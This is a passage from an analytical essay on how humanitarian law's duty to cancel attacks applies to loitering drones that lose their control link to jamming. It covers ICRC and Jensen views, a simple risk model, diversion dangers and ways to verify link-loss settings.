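The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the duty to cancel continues during an attack, so instructions given in advance are not enough on their own. A technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not satisfy the duty of precaution by itself either. An attacker also can't excuse a missing precaution by citing the weapon's limitations if another available weapon would have made that precaution feasible. The law may then require the attacker to use the other weapon.

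The ICRC's example is a weapon that attacks too fast for anyone to intervene, but the same reasoning covers a drone that its commander expects the enemy to jam. If the army also had a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt, the commander might have to use it instead. If the only alternative were artillery, the jammed drone might be the more careful choice, since nobody can recall a shell either.

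The ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons won't allow intervention, but wants these to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup. Their users must also make sure before launch that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its mission, would be lawful. For the Case B drone, they would have to make sure of this for every vehicle it might attack in 100 square kilometres of countryside.

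### The comparison with a missile

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a shot from a field gun, cannot be cancelled once they have begun. Jensen quotes Horowitz and Scharre, who trace this problem back to the first thrown rock. With such weapons, the attacker must keep checking the target until launch and cancel if the attack would become unlawful. Some American munitions can complete the whole attack sequence after a person fires them (CNAS, 2021). If these weapons are lawful, the argument goes, a commander can satisfy the law by setting suitable limits before launch.

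But Jensen holds that all autonomous weapons, unlike shells, must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence they receive from outside or develop themselves. A jammed drone can receive nothing from outside, so it would have to rely on its own sensors. In Case A, its software would have to detect the family and break off the attack.

Testing would have to show whether software can make that judgment, and Jensen leaves the question to weapons reviews. A developer could instead use a cruder rule, such as aborting whenever the camera detects a civilian vehicle within 50 metres of the target. This rule would work without a link, but it would rule out some lawful attacks. It also wouldn't help if the camera mistook the family's car for a military one.

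Both positions would weigh against a drone that keeps attacking whatever its own sensors detect, but they differ over whether a machine's check can replace a person's. The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that decision to a machine. Jensen replies that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself".

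Jensen's reading fits the words "becomes apparent", which don't specify to whom. The ICRC can point to other parts of the article, which address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Even on Jensen's reading, a drone with a time limit but no way to break off an attack early would not comply, so preset limits alone are not enough for an autonomous weapon.

### A simple model of an ageing picture

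The missile comparison depends heavily on time, which can be illustrated with a simple model that uses invented rates. Suppose events that would make a strike unlawful, such as a family arriving beside the target, occur randomly at a constant average rate *r*. The chance that at least one has occurred by time *t* after a person last looked is then 1 − e^(−*rt*).

| Time since the last human look | Open country (one change per 10 hours) | Village road (one per hour) | Town street (one per 10 minutes) |
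|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, a short missile flight | 0.06% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 5 minutes, Case A if the drone strikes at minute 25 | 0.8% | 8% | 39% |
| 40 minutes, Case B at the end of the mission | 6% | 49% | 98% |
| 9 hours, the longest flight of Israel's Harpy NG | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

On the village road, the chance of a change is nearly 90 times higher after 40 minutes than after 20 seconds. A commander who wanted to keep that chance below 5% would need the drone to strike within about 31 minutes in open country, three minutes on the village road and 31 seconds on the town street. A single time limit for all jammed drones would therefore be too strict in some places and far too loose in others.

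The model measures how stale the operator's information is. For an unlawful strike to occur, the drone would also have to attack the place that had changed, and its software would have to miss the change. The model also ignores the possibility that the family might drive away again. But the real rate may jump once an attack begins and people flee along the roads.

The model also assumes that somebody looked at the area. The camera on the Case B drone could not have watched all 100 square kilometres at once, so operators may have last looked at much of the square before launch. This supports the ICRC's view that the risk of change grows with the size of the area and the pace of events as well as with time.

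### Whether stopping rewards jamming

The main military objection to stopping, which Scharre raised in *Army of None*, is that a force whose drones stop when jammed may lose a valuable advantage. If every drone holds its fire after three minutes without a signal, an enemy with one jammer could defeat 20 drones without shooting any down. The enemy would have good reason to buy more jammers.

How much the enemy gains from jamming depends on the rule. Under a rule like the American clause of 2012, a drone could still finish an attack on a target its operator had already selected, so the enemy would have to jam it before the operator selected one. Jamming is also risky, because a jammer's transmissions can reveal its position. And cheap decoys can fool a drone that chooses its own targets, which may attack a plywood truck that an operator would have recognised. These replies weaken the objection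 but don't remove it, since a drone that stops at minute 20 in Case B still loses two-thirds of its mission.

Scharre also wrote a paper for the think tank CNAS about the opposite danger. It compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which keep a human "in the loop", on how likely a loss of control is and how bad the consequences would be. Jamming makes the consequences worse. If one of 20 drones hits a farm lorry by mistake, an operator with a working link can call off the other 19. If the link is jammed, all 20 could make the same mistake because they run the same software.

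A working link does not guarantee a good human check, however. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* notes that a supervisor needs an understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a link or physical controls. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Jensen cites an example by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot can't see the target through bad weather and relies on the briefing and the aircraft's systems. But even a supervisor who caught only one mistake in five would prevent some deaths, so these weaknesses are a better argument for improving supervision than for removing it.

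The Modern War Institute article proposes a middle course: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A drone would lose permissions as soon as its link deteriorated but regain them slowly. It could stay partly useful in the meantime, because it might lose permission to pick new targets but keep permission to search. But the enemy could exploit the slow recovery. If the drone needed 60 seconds of clean signal to recover, five seconds of jamming every minute would keep it restricted indefinitely.

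A recall link also gives the enemy something to attack. *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a hypothetical state that hacks into an incoming missile and sends it back towards a civilian neighbourhood in the country that fired it. It suggests that the duty of precaution may require the launching state to protect its control system from intruders, but notes that no explicit state practice supports this yet. Designers could reduce the danger by limiting the link to a single command, "stop", so that an enemy who faked it could ground the drone but not redirect it.

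### The dangers of stopping

A weapon that stops its attack in flight still has to come down somewhere. Crews can divert a guided munition from its target in flight, a tactic called "shift cold". In another part of the CCDCOE exercise, an attacker learns that a missile is heading for a home with civilians inside and steers it into an empty car park nearby.

The CCDCOE analysis treats the diversion as cancelling one attack and starting another, because the attacker knowingly sends an explosive to a new place. The car park is a civilian object, so the attacker appears to break the rule against attacking civilian objects by obeying the duty to cancel the first attack. Some lawyers reply that a diversion made solely to protect civilians is only a cancellation. The analysis rejects this because it would make the definition of an attack depend on motive, but accepts that the law could solve the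 problem in other ways, for example by allowing a defence. Some such solution seems necessary, because penalising the attacker for choosing the car park would discourage diversions that save lives.

Jamming makes this problem harder because nobody can choose where the drone comes down once contact is lost. Someone has to choose the place before launch, and information about that place becomes outdated too. A field that was empty when the drone took off may have farm workers in it an hour later. A lake would be safer, and so would a mechanism that reliably disarms the warhead before the drone comes down, though a falling drone weighing several kilograms can still kill someone.

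These dangers are a reason to design how the flight ends carefully, but a weak argument for letting a jammed drone keep attacking. A loitering munition that finds no target will eventually run out of power, so its designers need a safe way to end the flight whichever rule applies. The argument is stronger in the last seconds of a dive, when turning away may be more dangerous than hitting the chosen target.

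Responsibility can also become unclear when both sides interfere with a weapon. In a third CCDCOE example, attacker and defender fight for control of a missile, and it crashes in a neighbourhood with no sign of military targets. Investigators can't establish who had control at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash. On the analysis's reasoning, the defender did not "attack" the neighbourhood, because an attack must be against the adversary and the neighbourhood was on the defender's own territory. The same reasoning would probably apply to a defender that jams a drone over its own town. But defenders have a separate duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control, so they should consider where a jammed drone might fall.

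### Whether outsiders can check the setting

A rule on link loss would be hard to verify because the weapon's response is a software setting. In *Working Paper #2* (2018) from ICRAC, a group that promotes robot arms control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann warned that converting some semi-autonomous weapons to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Remotely controlled vehicles that already have good sensors and computers might need only new software to become fully autonomous.

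Two drones with the same airframe, camera and warhead could behave differently when jammed, with one holding its fire and the other choosing a target. Inspectors can count tanks or measure missiles, but counting these drones would not show what they do without a link. Watching them in combat may not help much either, because a drone that hits a truck under jamming looks the same from the ground whether an operator selected the truck before the link failed or the software found it afterwards.

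Testing is the most direct check. The United States already requires its own testers to use realistic enemy countermeasures, and a treaty could let foreign observers watch a drone respond to a jammer. But the test would show only how the software loaded that day behaved under those conditions. The state being inspected could install another version afterwards, or write software that recognises a test, as Volkswagen did to cheat on diesel emissions. Observers would also learn how to defeat the drone, so states would probably refuse to show their most important weapons.

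Legal reviews can be more thorough, because a government's own lawyers can ask for the code and test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, and the ICRC says they must repeat the review after a modification that alters a weapon's function or effects. An update that let a jammed drone select targets should therefore trigger a new review. Jensen relies on these reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons can cancel attacks, but acknowledges that states do not always strictly observe the requirement. This seriously weakens the argument, because other governments usually can't tell whether a review took place or what it found. The ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

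Logs could show investigators what happened in a particular attack. The drone's own record may be destroyed with it, but the ground station can record when the link failed and which target, if any, the operator had selected. If the station recorded no selection before minute 20, the later attack was not Case A. The army that owns the log could alter it. To guard against this, the army could deposit a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, with an outside body soon after each mission. Investigators could later check the file against the hash, and the army wouldn't have to reveal the file's contents in the meantime. The hash would expose changes made after it was deposited but not a log that was false from the start, and the army could still refuse to hand over the file.

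A physical timer that cuts power to the fuze would be easier to inspect than the targeting software, because inspectors would need to understand only one small component. A seal could show whether anyone had opened it. Inspecting the timer would confirm that a drone can't detonate its warhead after minute 60, but not that it won't attack between minutes 20 and 60. The drone's owner could also replace the timer after the inspectors left.

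The voluntary exchanges of national practice that the United States proposed would demand the least of states, and allies who fight together could share more in private. Such exchanges might reveal that a government has no policy, but they can't prove that a government's weapons follow the policy it describes. An enemy may make the most thorough inspection if it recovers an unexploded drone and reads its software. But encryption may hide the settings, and a country at war has reasons to exaggerate what it finds.
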